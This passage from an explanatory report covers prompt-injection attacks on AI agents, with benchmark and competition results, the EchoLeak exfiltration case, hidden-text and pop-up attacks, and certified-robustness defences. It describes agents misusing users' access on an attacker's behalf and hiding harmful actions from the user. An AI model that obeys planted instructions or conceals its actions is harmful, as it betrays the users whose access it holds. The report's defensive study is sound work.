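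Vetting users is one way to reduce the harm from these mistakes, and answering flagged requests with a weaker model is another. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, flagged cybersecurity requests go to the older and less capable Opus 4.8. Someone with a legitimate question still gets an answer, while an attacker gains little beyond what Opus 4.8 already offered.

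## Agents that read web pages, email and code

A chatbot's classifiers have to stop attacks by its own users. An agent that browses the web or reads email also has to withstand indirect prompt injections that strangers plant in what it reads.

### From a web page to an unwanted action

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. In the notation of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, slightly simplified, the model's input at step t is

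Hₜ = (s, u, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

Here s is the developer's rules, u is the user's request, each a is an action the agent took, and each o is the result of an action, such as the text of a web page. The model chooses the next action based on this input. The program carries it out, appends the result and runs the model again. Unlike s and u, an o may contain text written by anyone. A hostile passage that enters at one step stays in the input for every later step.

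The user's request and the web pages, emails or code that an agent reads all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the user's words priority over a web page. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has learned to follow them only from examples, so it may not do so on unusual input. Databases had a similar weakness, because text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers largely solved this by sending the command and the data separately, but a language model has no separate input for data.

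Suppose a user asks an agent to find a pancake recipe and put the ingredients in her online shopping basket.

1. The agent opens a recipe page. The site's owner has added a line in white letters on a white background, telling AI assistants to include six jars of the owner's jam.
2. The program appends the text of the page, including the hidden line, to the model's input.
3. The model adds flour, eggs, milk and six jars of jam to the basket.
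4. The shop accepts the jam because the agent is logged in as the user.
5. The agent reports that the basket is ready.

The agent used its access to the basket on behalf of the site's owner, who had no access and did not steal a password or exploit a bug in the shop's software. Security engineers call a program that misuses its authority in this way a confused deputy. A hidden line could do far more harm if the agent could also read the user's mailbox or make payments.

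A rule to ignore every instruction on a web page would not work, because the user wants the agent to follow some of them, such as "Add two eggs" in a recipe. Installation notes, likewise, consist largely of commands for a coding agent to run. As He and colleagues point out, a model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing the request, but an agent that stops whenever a page looks suspicious leaves its user's task unfinished.

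### What AgentDojo measures

AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Nasr and colleagues retested several defences, measures both kinds of failure. Its four simulated settings are a workplace with email and files, a team chat, a bank and a travel service. It pairs each of its 97 user tasks with every attacker's task in the same setting, which gives 949 tests. In each test, the benchmark plants the attacker's instruction in something that a tool returns, such as an email. It then checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's, since an agent can do both or neither.

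Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for eleven models, which Reflection AI ran in its own agent software. Every test used one fixed message, written to look as if it came from the user. In a second set of runs, Reflection AI added a short policy instructing the agent to treat whatever its tools return as data. For each of five models, the table shows the share of the 949 tests in which the model carried out the attacker's task.

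| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The wide range suggests that training matters a lot. But Kimi K3's score of zero only measures its response to one message. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) gives a similar warning about GPT-5.5, which also scored zero on a multi-agent version of the benchmark with no added defence. The policy's success is also weak evidence, because similar prompting defences mostly failed once Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks. AgentDojo's standard attack can still identify a weak model, but it no longer distinguishes between strong ones.

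A low attack success rate can also reflect a model's poor ability to complete tasks. Nemotron 3 Ultra carried out the attacker's task in 1.2% of tests, but it completed only 61% of the ordinary tasks without an attack.

### Two competitions, two headlines

Gray Swan, a security company, has held public competitions to test what determined attackers can do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of one. In each scenario, an agent read something the attacker partly controlled, such as an email, a code comment or a web advertisement. In one example, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker, who writes part of a marketing email, has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

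An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates leave out attacks in which the agent took the harmful action but the user could see that it had. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those.

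Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to guess much of this, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. That claim may be too strong, because a better-funded team could do better than the average participant. The paper's authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were tested, but participants saw the models only under random names.

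The results of an earlier Gray Swan competition were much worse. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (July 2025) reports that all 22 models broke their rules in every scenario, and that a set of the best attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

| | Published July 2025 | Published March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
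| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Scenarios in which a model failed at least once | 100% for every model | 35% to 100%, depending on the model |

The two results are almost the same when measured per attempt. The near-100% figure is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, and it comes from selected attacks. The organisers picked 4,700 strong attacks from those that had worked and ran them against 19 models. One attack per scenario broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. After ten attacks per scenario, most models had failed in nearly all of them.

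The 2026 results depend just as much on how they are counted. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. Of the submitted attacks, 12.8% succeeded, four times the success rate across all attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts but failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results.

The close match between 3.4% and 3.2% is partly coincidence. The 2025 competition did not require attackers to hide what they had done, and it included direct attacks by the user, which succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for indirect injections.

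### What repeated attempts achieve

At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, ten attempts are enough for 59%.

The competition results provide a check on the assumption that attempts are independent. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, any one scenario would have an 80% chance of being broken, so about 30 of the 37 should have been broken, but only 13 were. Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, which probably explains part of the gap, but tests with a fixed number of attempts show the same pattern. The table's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6, which was operating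 a graphical interface without added safeguards, come from VentureBeat.

| Model | Success after one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | practically 100% | 78.6% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If scenario i has its own success rate pᵢ, the expected share of scenarios that fall within n attempts is

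average over i of [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ ]

If one scenario in ten has a success rate of 5% per attempt and the other nine are immune, the average rate is still 0.5%, but 100 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in only about 10% of scenarios instead of 39%. For a given average rate, differences between scenarios can only lower this share, so 39% is the upper limit for 100 independent attempts per scenario.

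This offers little reassurance to a user whose task is one of the weak ones. In the example, at least one of 100 attempts against a weak task succeeds more than 99% of the time, and an attacker who can choose a target will look for weak tasks.

An attacker can also test attacks in private and publish only those that work. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, and at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. An attacker with access to a similar agent might therefore need about 200 attempts to find text that works on Claude Opus 4.5, and could then put it on a page that thousands of agents read. The success rate on those agents could be far above 0.5%, though it would depend on how closely their tasks resembled the attacker's test task.

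Some attacks carry over to other tasks and models. Participants used one template, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

### Injections outside the laboratory

Researchers have also found such weaknesses in products. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email together with confidential documents. The instructions led Copilot to put confidential data into the web address of an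 image, and the data left the company when the employee's software tried to load the image, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

Attackers are also planting injections on the public web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google searched a collection of two to three billion pages per month, mostly blogs, forums and comment sections. Google found pranks and harmless guidance, such as a request that assistants "tweet like a bird", but also attempts to manipulate search results, steal access keys or delete a user's files. The security company Forcepoint found pages with complete payment instructions for agents that can spend money.

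Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but two measurements do not establish a trend, and the increase is hard to interpret without the number of pages involved. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspects that the attackers share tools. Forcepoint searched partly for telltale phrases, so it could have missed more careful attackers. Both companies counted injections on pages, so their figures do not show how many agents followed them.

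### Thousands of copies of one attack

Developers often harden agents through adversarial training on injections that a program has found. He et al. found that a program that finds more working attacks does not always produce a more robust agent.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that train a language model to write prompt injections. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the agent on each collection, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. Under the most effective attack, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy failed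 in 11.

If the two copies were equally robust, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The researchers also chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. But the larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four set-ups, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The researchers attribute the gap partly to the way the tools learn. For each task, a tool writes a group of injections, and each one earns a reward r of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Training then strengthens or weakens each injection according to

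A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight injections work, each of the two gets a value of about 1.7. A new trick and the thousandth copy of an old one get the same value, so a tool that has found one reliable trick has little reason to look for another. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

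An agent may therefore train on thousands of versions of one trick, such as a claim that the user's task is already complete. KataGo's network similarly learned the particular rings in its training data and then lost to slightly different ones.

PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, breaks successful attacks into reusable components and gives an extra reward when the known components cannot explain a new success. It also trains the agent with feedback on individual tokens, because a single score for a whole task does not identify the step that went wrong and can teach the agent to quit at the first sign of trouble. On AgentDojo, standard attacks succeeded against the trained agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times broke up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% for the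 original. These are good results, but they come from small models and from tests that the researchers ran themselves.

### Pop-ups that look legitimate

Agents that operate a browser can also be attacked through what appears on the screen. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built copies of ten well-known websites and added pop-ups that ask the agent to sign in again, confirm that it is human or allow notifications. The wording is harmless and the screen does not show where the button leads, so a defence that inspects only a screenshot cannot detect the fake login page or malicious download behind it.

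An attacking model could change the pop-up's wording and appearance up to ten times, using the defence's responses as a guide. The attacks then succeeded in about 92% of runs, on average, against the defended agents. But the main agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and the original pop-ups had already succeeded against it about 90% of the time when it was undefended. Most of the defences had almost no effect even before the attacker adapted, so the average is weak evidence of how much adaptation helps.

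Some defences worked at first but became much less effective once attacks were adapted to them. SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious features in screenshots, initially cut the attack success rate to 15.9% for an agent that also reads the page's code and 24.3% for one that sees only the screen. Adapted attacks raised these rates to 80.6% and 78.3%. Against a defence that shows the screen-only agent examples of safe behaviour, adaptation raised the success rate from 36.9% to 69.8%.

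Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages, and its failure rate fell to zero. However, it then raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for the screen-only agent and 77% for the other agent. They tested it only against the original pop-ups, so the result does not show that it would resist pop-ups newly adapted to evade it.

### What developers report

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. In its browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker made 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic reports that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was higher, at 13.8%, but the improved safeguards made a larger difference than the change of model.

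Attack success rates vary greatly with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all attacks in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. On a graphical interface, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For browser use by the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gives a rate of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The 31.5% is much higher than Opus 4.5's 8.0%, but the tests probably differed, so this does not establish that the newer model was easier to hijack.

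The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports Anthropic's strongest results among these models. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

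Other developers publish less, at least in the documents that VentureBeat compared in 2026. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. Reflection AI reports results for Beam both per injection and per scenario. Gray Swan's attack program made as many as 200 attempts per scenario. Individual injections rarely worked, but at least one succeeded in most scenarios. The program had been trained against Claude models, so comparisons between Beam and Claude are unreliable.

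### Falling rates and the structural objection

Developers have good evidence that training and safeguards reduce the risk. Claude Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on the same measure, and Google's models have also improved. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks from their competition, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that gap may exist because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

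Progress is less even across the industry. *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average according to an AI judge, and 15.4% according to automatic checks. Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.4 (12.6%) than against GPT-5 (26.3%), but the small GPT-5-Nano had a lower rate than both (8.4%). In the competition, general ability was only weakly related to robustness, and the relationship could easily be due to chance.

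Critics argue that training can make errors less likely but cannot remove the underlying flaw, because the model still has to infer which instructions to follow. The template that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models supports this view, since it suggests that models from different developers share a weakness. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

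Agents receive instructions and information through the same channels, which is a convincing reason to think their security cannot be guaranteed, but it does not imply a minimum failure rate. People also receive both through the same channels, and some fall for fraudulent emails, yet companies still let employees read their mail. The comparison is limited because thousands of agents may run the same model and fail on the same text, while employees differ from one another.

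The acceptable attack success rate depends on what the agent can do. Forcepoint considers a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise pages, but not if it can send email, run commands or make payments. A 2% success rate after 15 attempts may be acceptable for the summariser, but it is too high for an agent that controls a bank account, unless something outside the model limits which payments the agent can make.

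## Mathematical certificates for neural networks

A network that has withstood every attack so far may still fail on the next one. A certificate rules this out for one set of perturbed inputs by proving that none of them changes the output or breaks a stated property. Researchers can obtain such a proof by analysing the network's arithmetic, which they call verification, or by running the network on many altered copies of an input and proving that the combined answer is stable.

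### Proving that a network never gives certain advice

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 small neural networks to choose its advice. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

Testing cannot cover every combination of distances, angles and speeds, so in *Reluplex* (2017) Guy Katz and others used proofs to check ten properties of these networks. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one. They proved it for 42 of the networks.

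To prove a property, a solver searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the property's conditions but gives a forbidden output. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds. The search is difficult because each neuron computes a weighted sum z and outputs max(0, z), a function called a ReLU. If the signs of these sums were known, the network would reduce to linear equations, which standard software could search quickly. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there are 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of positive and negative sums.

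*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that this splitting into cases is what limits such solvers. Reluplex delays splitting as long as possible. It solves the linear part while ignoring the ReLU rule, then repairs neurons whose values break the rule. It splits a neuron into two cases only if the repairs keep failing, and many neurons never reach that stage. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes the method as sound and complete, which means that its answers are correct and that it would eventually answer every query, though possibly after a long time.

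Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could, but these networks were still tiny, with some 13,000 parameters each. The proofs also cover only the networks. If a faulty sensor reports the wrong distance, a network that works as proven may still give the wrong advice for the aircraft's actual situation.

### Bounds instead of cases

Most current tools avoid much of the case-splitting by calculating limits on what each neuron can output. Consider a toy network with one input x between −1 and 1:

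h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method tracks a range for each neuron. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so this method proves only that y is at most 2. The true maximum is 1 because h₁ and h₂ cannot both be positive, but the separate ranges do not capture this.

Bound propagation with straight lines does better. On this range, h₁ is never above (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property without splitting into cases.

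In a large network even these bounds become loose, because small errors accumulate from layer to layer. The tool then uses a method called branch and bound. It splits one uncertain neuron into its positive and negative cases, recalculates the bounds for each, and repeats this until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. If the bounds are too loose to give a proof, the network may still have the property.

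### What verifiers could handle in 2026

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare thirteen tools on the same problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

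The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries with a time limit of under two minutes per query. They found counterexamples for 47, so the network violated the requirement in about a quarter of the queries. The table shows the winner's results on these and some harder problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
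|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its queries let the attacker change only one pixel, which leaves most neurons with little room to vary. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller but harder to verify, because their layers use more complicated functions than the ReLU and because the people who set the problem removed the images that a simple method could already verify. That filtering also means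 that the share of solved queries does not measure how robust the networks are.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, 77 more than the winner, but nobody has confirmed them. The pictures had been screened to remove those with easily found counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" every time might go undetected. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems.

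The traffic sign result is discouraging for autonomous vehicles because no tool in the contest proved any of the queries. The queries covered three images for each of three networks, with five sizes of pixel change.

Making a network easy to verify also lowers its accuracy. The contest included six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel, the best of these had a certified accuracy of 35.49%, meaning that it classified that share of test pictures correctly and provably kept doing so under attack. The most robust model on the RobustBench leaderboard may be much better, with 75.28% accuracy under attack, but nobody has proved that figure. Weak verification explains very little of the gap, because the verifier ran out of time on only 1.34% of pictures, so the easily verified network really is less robust.

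A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, lost points for 94 wrong or unsupported answers. Even the winner had one, on a set of problems designed to hide counterexamples from verifiers. Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network computes with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Such checks may become more important as AI systems write the verifiers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was written in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and had no wrong answers.

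Mathematical certificates are still mostly out of reach for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and tries to show that small changes to its internal numbers leave the next word unchanged. An earlier setting, with a safety multiplier of 1.5, produced some false certificates. With the multiplier raised to 2, none appeared in 150 GPT-2 tests, but the share of certified cases fell from 54% to 40% at one size of change. Because the multiplier was chosen for passing tests, the certificates are evidence of robustness rather than proof. Users also can't make such small changes by typing, because replacing a token usually moves its embedding much further.

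### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed that randomised smoothing works with any classifier, however large, that can be run many times. The method does not require analysing the network itself.

The method adds random noise to a picture, asks the classifier for its answer, repeats this with fresh noise, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for every pixel value. Suppose the classifier gives answer A on a share p of all possible noisy copies. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance r, the share that still gives A is at least

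Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The bound holds because the noisy copies of the original picture and those of the altered one overlap heavily. If nearly all of the first group give answer A, the overlap must contain many copies that give A as well. The majority is safe as long as the bound stays above one half, which is true for every r smaller than

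σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16. No attack can alter the smoothed classifier's answer with a change shorter than this.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the attacker spreads a change of 1.16 evenly over all of them, each moves by about 0.003, or three quarters of a brightness step. Turning a single black pixel white takes a distance of √3, or 1.73, which is already more than 1.16. The certificate therefore covers faint changes to the whole picture but not a sticker placed on part of it.

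The certificate does not cover the standard CIFAR-10 attack either. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and changing every one by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74. The smoothed classifier might well withstand such an attack, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

Nobody can test every noisy copy, so researchers estimate p from a sample. If the classifier gives the same answer for all 688 copies in a sample, p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. If it does so for 100,000 copies, the bound on p rises to about 0.99993, but the radius grows only from 1.16 to 1.91. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more noise, which causes the classifier to make more mistakes. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5.

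### Guaranteed reward for control agents

A certified lower limit on reward can rule out a stronger attacker, which tests like those by Andam and colleagues cannot do. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) obtained such a limit with policy smoothing, which adds random noise to every observation before the agent acts on it.

The proof for pictures does not carry over directly, because an attacker who falsifies observations can wait to see what the agent does before choosing the next change. Kumar and colleagues proved that the same kind of bound still holds if the attacker has a total budget B for the whole episode, again measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. If the agent earns at least t on a share p of noisy episodes, then under attack

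P(reward is at least t) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Suppose an agent balances a pole for at least 180 steps in 95% of noisy episodes and earns one point per step. If B equals σ, an attacker can lower that share to no less than 74%, so the average reward stays above 133. If B equals 2σ, the guaranteed share falls to 36% and the guaranteed average reward to 65.

An attacker who spreads the budget B equally over 200 steps can change each observation by only B/√200, or about 7% of B. Changing every observation by σ would take a budget of about 14σ, for which the bound is practically zero. The agent also always has to act on noisy observations, even when nobody attacks it.

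*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) offers a certificate for each decision. It averages the agent's estimate of each action's value over noisy observations and scales the averages to lie between 0 and 1. If the best action has value v₁ and the next best has v₂, the agent's choice cannot change within a radius of

(σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(v₁) − Φ⁻¹(v₂) ]

With σ = 0.1, v₁ = 0.9 and v₂ = 0.6, the radius is about 0.05. If the attacker can exceed the radius, the agent might choose another action, so one version of CROP follows every action that remains possible and reports the lowest total reward it finds. This is a lower bound on the agent's total reward even if the attacker can interfere at every step, but the number of episodes to check grows quickly. Two possible actions at each of 20 uncertain steps give about a million episodes.

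Both approaches protect against false observations, but not against an opponent who lies down in front of the agent, because that changes the actual state of the game, which the agent observes correctly.

### Patches on a picture

A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so defending against it requires a different certificate. PatchCleanser, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, uses a set of masks sized and placed so that at least one completely covers the sticker wherever the attacker puts it.

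1. The system covers the picture with each mask in turn and records the classifier's answers.
2. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
3. If some answers differ from the majority, it takes each of the pictures behind them and adds every mask a second time. If all the answers for one of these pictures agree with its original answer, the system returns it.
4. If none passes this test, the system returns the majority answer.

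The certificate requires the classifier to be right about the clean picture under every pair of masks. Then a wrong minority answer cannot pass step 3, because one of the second masks hides the sticker and restores the right answer. If the majority answer is wrong, the mask that hides the sticker still gives the right answer, which passes step 3 because adding a second mask does not change it.

With 36 masks, an engineer has to check 666 combinations per picture, including single masks. The classifier itself can be any network. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, wherever it was placed. This result is far stronger than those of the contest's traffic sign networks, but it is for a different kind of change and for ordinary photographs rather than signs.

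A car would face harder conditions. A certificate for one small square does not cover two large printed bars like those in the recent road sign test, and the larger masks needed for them would hide more of the sign's text. A certificate for stickers would not help against DiffSign's posters either, because a poster is not a patch on a genuine sign and has no correct reading underneath it. However, if a car stores the signs it detects, one certified detection during the approach would be enough against hiding attacks.

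### Erasing what the attacker added

For text, Kumar and others (2023) proposed erase-and-check, which protects a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. Suppose an attacker appends up to 20 tokens of gibberish to a harmful request. The method runs the filter on the full prompt and on each version with the last 1 to 20 tokens removed. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

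If the attacker added no more than 20 tokens at the end, one of the versions is exactly the original request. The guarantee therefore covers every possible suffix of up to 20 tokens, but only for requests that the filter recognises as harmful when nothing has been added. If the filter catches 90% of clean harmful requests, the certified detection rate is 90%.

The number of filter calls depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If the attacker can insert them anywhere, the method has to try every combination of tokens that might have been added. For a prompt of 100 tokens, up to three of them added, this takes 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751 filter calls.

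| What the attacker may add to a 100-token prompt | Filter calls |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One token anywhere | 101 |
| Up to three tokens anywhere | 166,751 |
| Up to 20 tokens anywhere | about 7 × 10^20 |

At a hundredth of a second per call, checking for three tokens would take 28 minutes and checking for 20 would take far longer than the age of the universe. Erase-and-check needs little computation to cover a single block of tokens anywhere in the text, because it only has to erase one block at each possible position. This includes blocks at the beginning, where the adversarial training of Howe and colleagues was unreliable. The method is impractical against scattered tokens because there are too many combinations to erase.

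Extra calls also increase false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 calls would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The versions are nearly identical, so the real rate should be lower, but a fragment of a harmless sentence may look more harmful than the whole sentence.

### Smoothing a prompt

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 apply randomised smoothing to text. Gaussian noise can't meaningfully be added to a word, so these methods hide words at random instead. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep the developer's template intact and show the model only k of the user's N tokens at a time. They then take a majority vote between refusing and complying across these partial prompts. They also train the model on such prompts, because an ordinary model handles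 them badly.

If an attacker replaces R tokens, the chance that a random view contains none of them is

q = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. Views without a replaced token give the same answer as before. In the worst case, all the others switch from the leading answer A to its rival B. The vote is therefore safe if

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − q)

This is the standard condition, but Cheng and colleagues print one that is too weak, p_A − p_B > 1 − 2q, in both their derivation and their algorithm. Suppose a prompt has three tokens and the model sees one at a time. Two views lead to a refusal and one to compliance, so the majority refuses. An attacker can reverse the vote by replacing one of the two tokens that led to refusals. Here q is 2/3, and the printed condition certifies the prompt against one replacement because the gap of 1/3 is greater than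 −1/3. The standard condition requires a gap above 2/3, so it correctly does not certify the prompt. Any certified radius calculated with the printed formula may therefore be too large.

The correct condition is very demanding. If an attacker can replace 20 tokens in a 100-token prompt, a certificate is possible only if each view gives the model at most three tokens. With three, the model must answer correctly on over 99% of views, and few requests are recognisable from three scattered tokens. Even if the attacker can replace only one token, each view must contain fewer than half of the prompt's tokens.

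Cheng and colleagues report that their method reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, while preserving 94.1% performance on harmless prompts. These results are good, but they measure empirical robustness against the attacks tested. The paper calls its certificate deterministic, although the shares come from sampled views and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, typically set at 0.1%. The proof covers only token replacements in a prompt of fixed length. It doesn't cover inserting or deleting a token, because that shifts all the later ones.

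Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, try to get larger certificates by filling the hidden positions with similar words, so that the model sees a complete sentence. Their condition is

p_A − p_B > 2γ(1 − q)

with a "stability factor" γ between 0 and 1. A smaller γ gives a larger certified radius. The usual proof depends on hidden words leaving no trace, however. If the attacker writes "terrible" and the system replaces it with the synonym "awful", the attacker's meaning gets through even though the word itself is gone. The guarantee then needs the additional assumption that such replacements cannot influence the answer by more than γ allows.

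CluCERT makes two more changes that need assumptions. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words, and the certificate counts changes to the shortened text. One changed word in the original might count as several changes if it alters which words the model keeps. The method also groups the altered sentences by meaning and discards all but the largest group. The theorem that this increases the radius assumes that discarding sentences raises the leading answer's share and lowers the other answers' shares, which may not hold under attack.

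Some recent certificates cover random changes to the input rather than attacks. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, bound how far random typos and formatting changes are likely to shift a model's internal signals. Such a bound can hold with high probability even if a deliberately chosen typo still makes the model fail.

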